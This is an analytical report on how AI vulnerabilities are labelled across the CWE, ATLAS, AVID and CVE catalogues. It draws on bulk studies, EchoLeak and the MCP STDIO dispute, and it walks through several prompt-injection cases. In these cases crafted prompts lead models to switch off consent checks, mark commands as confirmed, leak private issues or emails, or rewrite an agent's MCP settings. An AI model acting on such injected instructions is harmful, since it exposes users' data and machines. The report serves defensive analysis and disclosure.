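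This could describe many combined exploits, but MITRE discourages people from using CWE-1426 for real vulnerabilities. It may still change the entry substantially, and people frequently misinterpret it. It suggests looking for a more familiar weakness:

| Label | When MITRE suggests using it |
|---|---|
| CWE-77, command injection | Most prompt injection attacks that add prompts to the model's input or output |
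| CWE-94, code injection | Model output goes straight to a component that runs it as code |
| CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping | The product should have encoded or escaped the model's output |

The first row is confusing now because MITRE wrote this entry in June and July 2024, before it published CWE-1427, which it classified as a more specific type of CWE-77. Someone who starts from CWE-1426 may therefore end up with the general label, CWE-77, instead of the specific one they would get by starting from CWE-1427.

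MITRE is right about misinterpretation, judging by the three records that GCVE's database lists under CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*. Two come from Mattermost, which makes workplace messaging software. In one, Mattermost's AI plugin did not restrict which internet domains the model could ask to contact, so a user could steal data by injecting a prompt through the plugin's Jira tool. That is at least related to CWE-1426, because the model's request went unchecked. In the other, Mattermost didn't enforce access permissions on its Agents plugin, so users could find out when other people had read a channel. The description doesn't mention model output, and CWE-862, missing authorization, looks like a better label.

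In its notes on CWE-1426, MITRE explains why ordinary labels often work. Many real cases of prompt injection look to MITRE like standard injection flaws, except that the vulnerable component gets its input from a model instead of directly from the attacker. MITRE compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text and later uses it unsafely in a database command.

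This comparison is stronger than NVIDIA's, which puts the model in the place of the database. MITRE treats the model as something the attacker's text passes through on its way to a program with a real flaw, which that program's developer can often fix completely. The comparison works well for variant C, where the lookup tool should have checked the name it received. It doesn't help much with variant B, where the model sends a well-formed request that the assistant has permission to make.

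### Newer AI entries, and the old ones beside them

In September 2025, MITRE added another AI weakness, *CWE-1434*, which covers unsafe settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In its example, a developer sets a coding assistant's temperature too high, and the assistant recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker who predicts an invented name can publish a malicious package under it, which users will download when they run the suggested code. The attack involves no injection, and whoever chose the setting made the mistake.

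Even so, it is hard to say when a setting becomes a mistake. MITRE writes that nobody can work out the best temperature in advance, and that even a very low temperature leaves some risk. When it published the entry, MITRE knew of no clear examples among CVEs. It suspects that some exist but that reporters describe the damage rather than the settings that caused it, or can't see those settings.

MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, a guide to weaknesses in AI products, was published in April 2026 and contains 17 entries. Only four are specific to AI: the three above and CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that an attacker can fool by altering an image or a sound. The other 13 also occur in ordinary software. They include CWE-862, missing authorization, which describes the lookup tool in variants A and C. CWE-250, running with more privileges than necessary, is also among them and describes the assistant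 in variant B. MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name for CWE-250.

MITRE says many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve common weaknesses like these. It also acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses, partly because so much research has focused on attacks.

In the same notes, MITRE defines most weaknesses by potentially insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or, as in machine learning, data. A tendency learned from data can therefore be a weakness, so NVIDIA's defence that a model only applies its parameters as trained would be unconvincing. But MITRE has made limited use of this definition. The April guide has no separate entry for a model that follows instructions in untrusted text, and the closest is still CWE-1427, which mainly describes what the surrounding product does.

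### Two records with the same label

GitLab runs a platform where programmers store code and track problems in entries called issues. The CVE Program's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) records CVE-2024-3303, a vulnerability that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab labelled the vulnerability CWE-1427, named its own product as affected and told users to upgrade.

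A customer can learn from this who had to make the repair, but not what the repair was. GitLab might have rebuilt the prompt, limited which issues the AI feature could read or closed the route by which the text escaped. These repairs would correspond to different weaknesses. The record's one-sentence description doesn't show which one GitLab made, and GitLab marked both supporting links as requiring permission. *CVE-2024-3303*, a copy of the US National Vulnerability Database's history for the record, shows that in August 2025 the database's analysts entered a code meaning that they had too little information to choose a weakness. GitLab may well have chosen correctly, since it knew what it had changed, but outsiders had to trust its choice.

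In October 2026, GitLab gave a little more detail about a new flaw, CVE-2026-96893, which it attributed to the way it constructed the AI's conversation context. A logged-in user could insert content into an agent's instructions and make the agent run commands that appeared to come from someone else. This description matches CWE-1427 quite closely.

The label fits much less well for a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for agents. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the official record for CVE-2026-78379, published on 25 August 2026. One of the tools runs Python code and is supposed to get a person's consent first. A crafted prompt could make the model call that tool through another tool, with an option that turned off the consent step. The attacker could then run any Python code on the agent's computer. Amazon rated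 the severity at 9.2 out of 10 on the latest version of CVSS and fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5 of the package.

Amazon's title for the record, "Consent bypass", describes the mistake well. But the label is CWE-1427, and Amazon's description places the improper handling of prompts in the Python tool. As described, that tool doesn't build prompts; it receives a call that the model has already produced. A developer who followed the label might rewrite the agent's prompt and leave the consent step just as easy to bypass.

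| | CVE-2024-3303 | CVE-2026-78379 |
|---|---|---|
| Product named | GitLab | Amazon Strands Agents Tools |
| Harm | Leak of a private issue | Running code on the agent's computer |
| Label | CWE-1427 | CWE-1427 |
| Mistake described | None beyond the label | The model could turn off a tool's request for consent |
| Repair | Upgrade GitLab | Upgrade the tools package |

In both cases the product's maker accepted responsibility, and no model is listed as an affected product. This is consistent with the CVE rules, but it doesn't show that the models were not at fault, because a CNA that covers only its own products couldn't have named another maker's model.

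Amazon has since published a similar record about Strands, which includes a tool that reads an agent's environment variables. These often contain passwords, and the tool normally hides the secret ones, but before version 0.8.6 a crafted prompt could turn the hiding off. A related record covers MoviePilot, a media program whose command tool screened out dangerous commands. An attacker could bypass the screening by getting the model to mark a command as confirmed. All three records carry CWE-1427, although in each case the developer had let the model control a safeguard against its own mistakes.

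The MITRE account cmullaly-mitre (2025) proposed a new weakness called *Bypass of Human Authorization Controls*. According to the proposal, most agents can't trust everything in their context, so developers make a person approve dangerous actions. The new weakness would suit the Python tool better than CWE-1427 does, though MITRE's April guide didn't include it.

CWE can also describe an attack that depends on several weaknesses. A chain is a set of weaknesses that an attacker has to reach one after another, and a composite is a set that must all be present at once. In its entry for CWE-1427, MITRE describes a chain in a library that uses a model to write database queries. Prompt injection changes the prompt, and the library then runs the attacker's Python code instead of the code meant to draw a chart. The second weakness in the chain is code injection (CWE-94).

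A chain shows that one weakness led to another and that fixing either can break the sequence, which is helpful when different people are responsible for each. CVE Records don't always include this information. For example, VulDB's record for DeepSeek-Reasonix lists two labels without indicating whether one weakness led to the other.

### ATLAS lists what attackers do

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting code to run or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Mitigations are defences against particular techniques, and case studies describe real incidents and research demonstrations as sequences of techniques. According to the news digest Last Week in AI, ATLAS had 84 techniques across 16 tactics in February 2026. Recent additions included publishing a poisoned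 tool for agents to use and escaping from an isolated environment to the computer that hosts it.

In ATLAS, prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, with separate sub-techniques for direct and indirect injection. Jailbreaking is AML.T0054, and ATLAS treats it as something an attacker can do through an injection, so it doesn't separate the two as sharply as Willison does. AML.T0053 covers attackers who use an agent's tools. MITRE renamed it from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", which fits variant B better because the attacker there uses tools that work as documented and doesn't compromise any of them.

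Knowing the ATLAS technique isn't enough to identify who was at fault, because the same action may succeed for very different reasons. *Prompt Injection*, a page from Gurple, a project that compares security catalogues, matches the ATLAS technique for prompt injection with six CWE entries, which range from building the prompt badly to running model output as code. Someone who knows only that an attacker injected a prompt still has to find out which of these mistakes, if any, the developers made.

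ATLAS's case study of MathGPT shows what the sequence of attacks leaves out. MathGPT was a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer mathematical questions. GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic, so the site had it turn each question into Python code, then ran the code and displayed the answer. In January 2023 a user found wording that made the model write other code. He obtained the site's GPT-3 API key, which would have let him spend the site's budget, and also made the site stop responding. After he reported this, the people responsible blocked certain prompts and replaced the key.

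In CWE's terms, the site had a fairly clear weakness because it ran code written by a model that took instructions from strangers, in a place where the code could read a secret key. MITRE recommends CWE-94 when a product feeds model output directly to something that executes it. This weakness is easy to miss in a list of attacker techniques because running the code was the website's normal behaviour, not a step the attacker took. The repairs didn't remove it. Blocking some prompts makes the injection harder, but if other wording still works, an attacker can get the new key too.

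ATLAS's mitigations are more helpful on this point because they include limiting what an agent's tools can do and having a person approve its actions. But they apply to anyone facing the technique, so a reader has to work out which company controls the relevant setting. MITRE's catalogues are also not well linked. A third MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, covers defences, but its page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists no related attack techniques or defences.

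### AVID records failures

AVID uses "vulnerability" far more loosely than the CVE Program does, to mean high-level evidence of a way AI systems fail. A report documents one example of such a failure, ideally in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and several reports can support one vulnerability. Neither a vulnerability nor a report has to involve an attacker or a security breach, so AVID can accept a jailbreak of a plain chatbot without deciding whether the jailbreak is a bug.

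AVID sorts entries by effect (security, ethics and performance) and by stage of development. The six stages run from understanding the problem, through preparing data and building the model, to evaluation and deployment. Entries can also name a developer, a deployer and the affected model, dataset or system. The separate developer and deployer fields are an advantage for combined exploits, because a CVE Record has only a vendor and a product.

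One of the earliest entries, AVID-2022-V001, concerns gender bias in how Google's language model bert-base-uncased completes sentences. AVID files it under ethics, as a problem of fairness between groups, and under the evaluation stage. A tester would notice this kind of bias during evaluation, but a model usually picks it up earlier, from its training text. The stage in an AVID entry therefore doesn't reliably show where someone made a mistake. Such bias would not normally meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability.

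### Variant C in all three catalogues

In variant C, the supplier of the lookup tool promised that the tool would return only the current customer's record, but its code never checks whose record it is returning. An attacker injects an instruction that makes the model request someone else's record. The table shows how each catalogue might describe this flaw, and whether the description would distinguish it from variant B, where the assistant has permission to read every account.

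| Catalogue | Likely entry for variant C | Different from variant B? | What a reader learns about the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-862, missing authorization, possibly as the second link in a chain after CWE-1427 | Usually, because CWE-250, unnecessary privileges, fits B better | What kind of check to add, but not to which product |
| ATLAS | Prompt injection, then use of an agent's tool to obtain data | No | General defences, but not who should apply them |
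| AVID | A security failure of the assistant | Only if the description explains the missing check | Possibly which developer and deployer to contact |

ATLAS can't distinguish the variants because the attacker does the same thing in both. That is fine for a catalogue meant for people who defend or test systems, since a retailer needs to watch for the same suspicious messages whichever mistake let them work. AVID could distinguish the variants, but whether it does depends on what the reporter knows. A customer who discovers the leak has seen only the assistant and would probably name that, so the entry might not mention the tool's supplier.

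CWE comes closest to identifying the repair, but it doesn't show who was responsible for making it. CWE-862 could apply to the lookup tools in both B and C, because its definition covers any missing authorization check, whether or not the supplier promised one. A reader would still need the supplier's documentation to tell the two cases apart.

The label is most useful on a CVE Record that names the right product. If a record for the lookup tool carried CWE-862, the supplier would know almost exactly what to fix. The same label on a record for the assistant might lead the application developer to look for a missing check in its own code. If the record named the lookup tool but carried CWE-1427, as Amazon's record for its Python tool did, the supplier could reasonably reply that its tool never builds a prompt.

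## Where has fault landed in published vulnerability records?

Three studies have counted vulnerability records in bulk. Two of them looked closely at the affected products, which were all open-source packages or similar software, never hosted models. Both drew their data from lists of software, which weakens this result as evidence about fault.

### How often does a recorded exploit need the model?

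The broadest study, Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025), used a team of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups. About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were related to AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of the total, or about 1,340) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, the software used to build and run AI. The remaining 0.52%, about 670 records, involved adversarial attacks on AI itself and became more common from 2024.

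The smallest group, with 670 records, is also the least certain. If the agents had wrongly put 0.5% of all the records into it, 640 of those 670 would be mistakes. An adversarial attack on AI can also succeed because of a mistake in an application, so these records aren't all evidence of a faulty model.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, used a definition much closer to a combined exploit. An "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerability is a software vulnerability triggered by the action of a language model. The model can act in three ways:

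- It writes something that other software runs, such as code or a database query.
- It chooses a tool or writes the tool's inputs.
- It produces output that other software displays or parses unsafely.

An "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerability also occurs in a system that uses a language model, but an attacker can exploit it without the model doing anything. Variant A of the support assistant is an example, because the attacker queries the lookup tool directly. Variant C is an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, and variant B would be one too if the broad permission counts as a vulnerability. The definition amounts to a test of whether the exploit needs the model, so it can identify combined exploits but not which part of one was at fault.

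Ma and colleagues searched three vulnerability databases for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and found 2,888 vulnerabilities after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then labelled each one independently, tracing how the attacker's input led to the harm, and settled disagreements by discussion. They classified 41 as LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, 75 as LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, and the other 2,772 as unrelated to language models.

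Only 1.4% of the vulnerabilities needed a model to act. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the researchers left out cases with too little evidence. But they found an even lower share, 11 of 1,229 (0.9%), in an earlier dataset of vulnerabilities in the language model supply chain. Many flaws that sound specific to AI don't involve a running model. For example, a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library (CVE-2024-11394) let a malicious model file run code on the victim's computer. The attack happened while the library was loading the file, before the model produced any output.

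### Familiar labels

GitHub publishes security advisories about flaws in open-source packages. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched these for terms related to language models and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories carried 99 different CWE labels. These were the ten most common:

| Label | What goes wrong | Times used |
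|---|---|---|
| CWE-94, code injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a program | 24 |
| CWE-77, command injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a command | 22 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | Loading a file or message runs harmful code | 22 |
| CWE-78, operating system command injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a command to the operating system | 19 |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | A web page runs an attacker's script | 19 |
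| CWE-22, path traversal | An attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| CWE-1333, inefficient regular expression | A text search takes far too long on certain inputs | 14 |
| CWE-770, allocation without limits | Nothing caps how much memory or other resources a request can claim | 12 |
| CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption | An attacker can exhaust the system's resources | 11 |
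| CWE-89, SQL injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a database command | 11 |

All of these mistakes are older than language models, and Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of new types of coding mistake specific to such systems. The mistakes are familiar partly because the keyword search also picked up unrelated software. Of the 133 packages in the advisories, 33 had purposes unrelated to language models.

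Shifat and colleagues don't conclude that the models are irrelevant, though. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories, after excluding the unrelated packages, and sorted them by OWASP's ten main risks for language model applications. Their agreement before they discussed their answers was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). The most common risks were supply chain problems in 44 advisories, excessive agency (the application gave the model too much permission or autonomy) in 20 and prompt injection in 18.

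The researchers found both prompt injection and excessive agency in ten advisories, a combination that comes close to the definition of a combined exploit. A reader couldn't have identified these advisories from the structured data, because GitHub's advisories have fields for the package, severity and weakness but none for whether a model was involved. In the researchers' view, CWE labels describe how the code failed, while OWASP's categories describe how the system's design exposed that failure to attackers.

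### Are the faults ordinary, or only the labels?

The familiar labels may reflect ordinary faults, or people may have no good way to record unusual ones.

The first explanation is clearly right for most of the records. When a package runs code hidden in a file, "unsafe deserialization" describes the mistake accurately and completely, whether the file contains a language model or a spreadsheet.

Fault is less clear in the records that do involve a model's behaviour. The most common labels among the 18 prompt injection advisories were command injection (five times) and cross-site scripting (four). These labels correctly identify something the developer should fix, but leave out how the attacker got there. The lack of a better label can't fully explain this, because CWE-1427, the label for badly built prompts, already existed. It isn't in the top ten, so it appeared at most 11 times in 295 advisories.

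People may also choose labels carelessly. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University acknowledged that the official pairings of CVEs with CWE labels, which he had used in his research, may contain noise.

Another way to test the first explanation is to measure how hard the flaws are to repair. If LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities were ordinary faults in every respect, they should be about as easy to fix as other flaws in the same kind of software. Ma and colleagues tested this with 20 AI repair configurations, pairing each of five tools (Agentless, Aider, AutoCodeRover, OpenHands and SWE-agent) with each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). Each configuration received a description of the vulnerability but no hints about the fix. A repair counted as a success only if the software still built, every version of the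 attack failed and the normal features still worked.

On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 36.6% of the LLM-ecosystem ones. All 20 did worse on the LLM-in-the-loop group. The best, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 56% of the LLM-ecosystem ones.

Success depended heavily on what the software did with the model's output. The last column combines the results of all 20 configurations.

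| What the software does with the model's output | Vulnerabilities | Repair attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 | 34% |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 | 12% |
| Uses a tool that the model chose, or inputs that it wrote | 7 | 10% |
| Displays it, for example as part of a web page | 4 | 8% |
| Parses it or passes it to other code | 3 | 55% |

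The last two rows cover only seven vulnerabilities, so a few more cases could easily change their percentages. Ma and colleagues suggest that flaws in the first row are easier to repair because the dangerous step is usually one obvious line of code. Repairing a tool requires blocking harmful actions while still allowing useful ones.

One failed repair involved LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, which ran database queries written by a model. An attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the computer (CVE-2024-12911). The AI tool's repair blocked queries containing certain words, but this also blocked harmless queries with one of those words in a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature that blocks the dangerous action however the query is worded. David C recommends this sort of deterministic safeguard.

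The developers' own fixes were also larger for LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others, although fixes in both groups typically changed only one file. The faults therefore seem ordinary, since in each case software trusted input it should have checked, but they seem harder to fix because the software must still accept a wide range of output from the model.

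The evidence that LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities are harder to repair isn't conclusive. The unadjusted odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for them as for others. When Ma and colleagues controlled for all their other factors together, such as programming language and severity, the figure rose to 0.78, and they give no confidence interval for it. They also tested AI tools, not human developers, and stronger models have appeared since.

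Ma and colleagues replayed fixed examples of malicious model output and checked whether the software handled them safely. They treat whether an attacker can get a model to produce such output as a separate problem. This is a sensible way to get repeatable tests, but because no live model took part, only a repair to the software could succeed. The experiment therefore can't show whether it would have been better to repair the model.

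LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities appear to be serious. Of the 41 vulnerabilities, 21 are rated critical, a larger share than in any of the groups Ma and colleagues compared them with. This is partly because 20 of them let an attacker influence code or expressions that the software then runs, which tends to get a high severity score with or without AI.

### What never becomes a record

All three studies can count only what someone published, and problems in models are less likely to be published than problems in ordinary software.

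Hosted services are the largest gap in these studies. Ma and colleagues started from open-source components, and Shifat and colleagues started from GitHub's advisories about packages. Neither group could have found a flaw attributed to a model that customers reach only through its provider's servers. Maugeri's data could have included hosted products, but the CVE rules often allow suppliers of those products to repair a flaw without disclosing it.

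Many reports also stay with the vendor or never reach it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors have no channel for receiving reports and that some of the others reject reports about model behavior. NVIDIA, which assigns CVE IDs for its own products, thinks models should almost never get one. If other organizations that assign CVE IDs follow the same policy, researchers will later find few records that name models, and people may take this as evidence that models are rarely at fault.

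Counting repairs from CVE Records probably also misses most of the repair work that model providers do. When the developers of a package fix a vulnerability, they publish a new version and tell users to upgrade, and the record lists the affected versions. When a provider trains a model to resist more injections, some combined exploits stop working in every application that uses the model, but usually nobody writes a record for any of them.

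*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) offers some evidence of what the records leave out. It examined security problems that developers of AI projects had discussed. These included problems with models and data, for which the developers often had no concrete solution. A developer's complaint is weaker evidence than a confirmed vulnerability, though, so these discussions can't show how many records are missing.

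The records aren't a good guide to actual attacks either. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, an analysis by the security company Expel, covered more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs from 50 vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. Most of what we know about AI vulnerabilities from CVEs therefore comes from what researchers decided to look for.

A much better test would compare all the reports vendors received with the records they published. Only the vendors could supply that data.

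### EchoLeak

One serious flaw in a hosted assistant did get a CVE Record. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee an email. The attack worked if the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if they never clicked on anything.

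Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack got past several safeguards:

| Step | What went wrong | Who controlled that part |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches Copilot | A classifier meant to catch prompt injections missed it, because the instructions appeared to be for the employee | Microsoft |
| The model reads the email along with private data | The model follows the stranger's instructions and puts private data into a web address in its reply | OpenAI made the model, GPT-4, and Microsoft chose what it could read |
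| Copilot prepares the reply for display | A filter that removes links to outside websites missed one way of writing them | Microsoft |
| The employee's browser loads an image from the address | The browser was allowed to contact only approved sites, but a Microsoft service on the list passed the request on to the attacker | Microsoft |

EchoLeak resembles both combined variants of the support assistant. Its link filter had a specific gap and failed to block what it was supposed to, as in variant C. The model could also read a stranger's message and the organisation's private data at the same time, as in variant B. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main chain and describes the chain as a mixture of traditional and AI flaws.

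Microsoft assigned a single ID, CVE-2025-32711. Its record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, names Microsoft 365 Copilot as the only affected product, with no version number, and carries the tag for exclusively hosted services. The one-sentence description attributes the leak to "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot". Microsoft didn't mention GPT-4, OpenAI, the email, the link filter or the list of approved sites. Someone who read only the record would learn that AI was involved, but not that the attack depended on a model following a stranger's instructions.

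The weakness label doesn't help much in locating the fault. Microsoft currently uses CWE-74, a broad category for software that fails to make its output safe for the next component. That could mean that Copilot passed the email to the model without neutralising the instructions in it, or that it passed the model's reply to the browser without removing the link. These mistakes need different repairs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows the label CWE-77, command injection, so Microsoft seems to have switched to the broader category later.

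In a related disagreement, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. One reason is that Microsoft marked the flaw's "scope" as changed, while the database's analysts marked it as unchanged. In CVSS, a changed scope means that a flaw in one component harms something under another component's control.

Microsoft made the repair on its own servers. It attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Information Security Buzz dates the final repair to May, and Microsoft published the record on 11 June. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. He said this was partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the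 problem to them. Working out who should fix a combined exploit can therefore be slow even when one company owns nearly every part of the system.

Microsoft said it had updated its products, its customers were unaffected and it was adding further defences. It didn't say which part it had changed. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports that later analyses found no sign of real attacks.

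The researchers are less inclined to treat EchoLeak as a bug in one product. Gruss blames a basic design flaw, that agents process trusted and untrusted data together, and thinks either the models or the applications built on them could be redesigned. Ravia describes the model as, in effect, a confused deputy. In a post about Ravia's article, Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products, and considers it another case of the lethal trifecta.

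It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as the researchers knew, no setting could have prevented the attack. But according to Aim Labs' Q&A page *EchoLeak*, organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If so, the default setting was part of the problem, and under the CVE rules an insecure default is the supplier's vulnerability.

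Naming Copilot was probably the right decision. Microsoft chose the model, decided what it could read and controlled all the safeguards that failed, so it could stop the attack whether or not OpenAI improved GPT-4. But the record is of little use to anyone else, because customers had nothing to install and companies building similar assistants would have had to read Ravia's article to find out what to check. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* has the same generic title and also requires no action from customers.

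### Researchers mostly study the model's input

The academic literature has nearly the opposite emphasis. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 papers on the security of agents and kept 85, published between 2023 and 2025. They sorted these by the part of the agent under attack, and a paper could count more than once:

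| Part of the agent under attack | Papers | Share of the 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, including prompt injection and jailbreaks | 56 | 66% |
| Reasoning, planning and memory | 35 | 41% |
| Communication with other agents and shared data | 24 | 28% |
| Actions, including misuse of tools and running harmful code | 4 | 4.7% |

The last figure may be too low, because a separate table in the review cites nine works on attacks against an agent's actions. Even nine would be only 11% of the 85 papers, so the imbalance would remain.

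Hossain and colleagues attribute it to convenience rather than to where the danger is. Anyone with access to a model's public interface can test whether the model follows a malicious prompt, whereas studying an agent's actions requires building an agent with working tools. Early research on language models had also concentrated on prompts, and later researchers kept that focus.

Convenience also affects the records, but it favours assigning fault to the software rather than the model. A CNA can most easily publish a record when it can name a product and recommend a new version, and that product is usually the software that acted on the model's output. Someone who relied on the records might therefore blame the software almost every time, even though the papers alone might suggest that combined exploits are mainly a problem with models.

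The difference is especially large for agents that run code. Only 3.5% of the papers Hossain and colleagues reviewed deal with the security of running code, yet in 20 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, the software ran model-written code or evaluated a model-written expression.

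## Is an unsafe shared protocol the fault of its author or of the products built on it?

Developers who give a model tools often don't write the connecting code themselves, so one design decision can affect hundreds of products. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for these connections. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation that December. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security argued that an unsafe design in MCP had left up to 200,000 installations open to complete takeover. OX wanted Anthropic to change the design, but Anthropic reportedly called the behaviour expected and left it to developers to check their inputs.

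### How a setting starts a program

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application that calls them for the model. The client and server can communicate over a network or, if they run on the same computer, through standard input and output (STDIO). These are channels that let one program pass text to another. For example, the developer of the retailer's support assistant could run the account lookup tool as a local MCP server.

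In STDIO mode the client has to start the server itself. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) describes roughly this sequence:

1. The client reads a setting that contains the name of a program and the options to run it with.
2. MCP's software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that developers build into their products, starts the program with the client's own permissions.
3. The client checks whether the program responds like an MCP server.

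The SDK doesn't limit the setting to MCP servers. If the setting names a program that deletes files, the SDK runs it, and the client gets an error only afterwards. A client can't find out how a program responds without starting it, so this order is not much of a mistake in itself, although flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's security tool, mocks it as executing first and validating second. But the SDK could compare the program with an approved list before running it.

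The setting is safe if the developer writes it and nobody else can change it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a fixed program name in the developer's code as the intended use, and passing a user's input into the setting as bad practice. Penligent, a security vendor, also says the danger arises when a product lets untrusted content reach the function that launches programs. Sometimes an outsider can type a command into a settings page. In other cases, they plant instructions that get a model to change the setting for them, which makes the attack a combined exploit.

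### What OX Security found

Four OX researchers started work in November 2025 and sent more than 30 reports to the makers of affected software before publishing on 15 April 2026. Their main figures rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| OX's figure | Where it comes from | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150 million downloads | Probably the sum of 73 million for MCP's Python SDK and 79 million for two products that use MCP, LiteLLM and FastMCP | One user can download a package many times |
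| 7,374 public servers | A search on Shodan, which indexes machines connected to the internet | Accounts differ on whether OX confirmed that these servers were vulnerable or only that they used STDIO |
| Up to 200,000 vulnerable installations | An extrapolation from the public servers | It assumes about 27 installations for every server found |
| Six production platforms | Running commands on live services with paying customers | Six services can't show how common the problem is |
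| Nine of 11 marketplaces for MCP servers | Submitting a harmless test server, which nine accepted | Users would still have to install it |

The successful attacks on six platforms are the best evidence that the problem is real. The 200,000 figure is weak evidence of its size, because a private installation that starts one fixed program may use the same SDK without giving outsiders a way in. OX also benefits from a large estimate because it sells software that detects this pattern, but that doesn't make the six attacks less convincing.

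### Twelve CVE IDs, one combined exploit

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 CVE IDs from its own research, each for a separate product, and five more that other researchers had obtained for similar flaws. Here are six of the 12, with the status of the repairs as OX and VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reported it in spring 2026:

| Product | CVE ID | How an attacker influences the setting | What the maker changed |
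|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway to many models | CVE-2026-30623 | Logs in and enters a command | Fixed it in version 1.83.7 |
| DocsGPT, an agent builder | CVE-2026-26015 | Requests STDIO mode, which the settings page doesn't offer | Repaired its hosted service and released a fix |
| Flowise, an agent builder | CVE-2026-40933 | Misuses the options of an approved program | Released a fix |
| Upsonic, an agent framework | CVE-2026-30625 | Misuses the options of an approved program | Added a warning |
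| GPT Researcher, a research agent | CVE-2025-65720 | Lures the user to a malicious web page | No fix listed |
| Windsurf, a code editor | CVE-2026-30615 | Gets the model to edit the settings file | No confirmed fix by 1 May |

Only the Windsurf attack depends on a model following instructions it should have ignored. The other 11 are closer to variant A of the support assistant, where the attacker doesn't need to deceive the model. The MCP dispute is therefore mostly about ordinary software, even though the software exists to serve models.

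In the Windsurf attack, a user copies an innocent-looking prompt from the attacker's website. The site then serves Windsurf different content with hidden instructions. The model follows them and adds a server to Windsurf's MCP settings, and Windsurf immediately starts the server without showing the user what changed. OX calls this a zero-click attack, which is a slight overstatement because the user has to visit the site and submit the prompt, but nobody has to approve anything afterwards.

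The attack needs a susceptible model, an agent with permission to edit its own settings, and an SDK that starts whatever the settings specify. This resembles variant B, where the tools work as documented but the agent has too much permission. OX found the same underlying behaviour in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those tools ask the user at least once before changing the settings file. Their makers don't consider the behaviour a vulnerability, because the user allowed the change.

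OX replies that users may approve the change without knowing what it does, and VentureBeat agrees that such a click isn't informed consent. This is a fair criticism of the approval prompts, but each tool's maker could fix its own prompt without any change to MCP, for example by showing the exact command.

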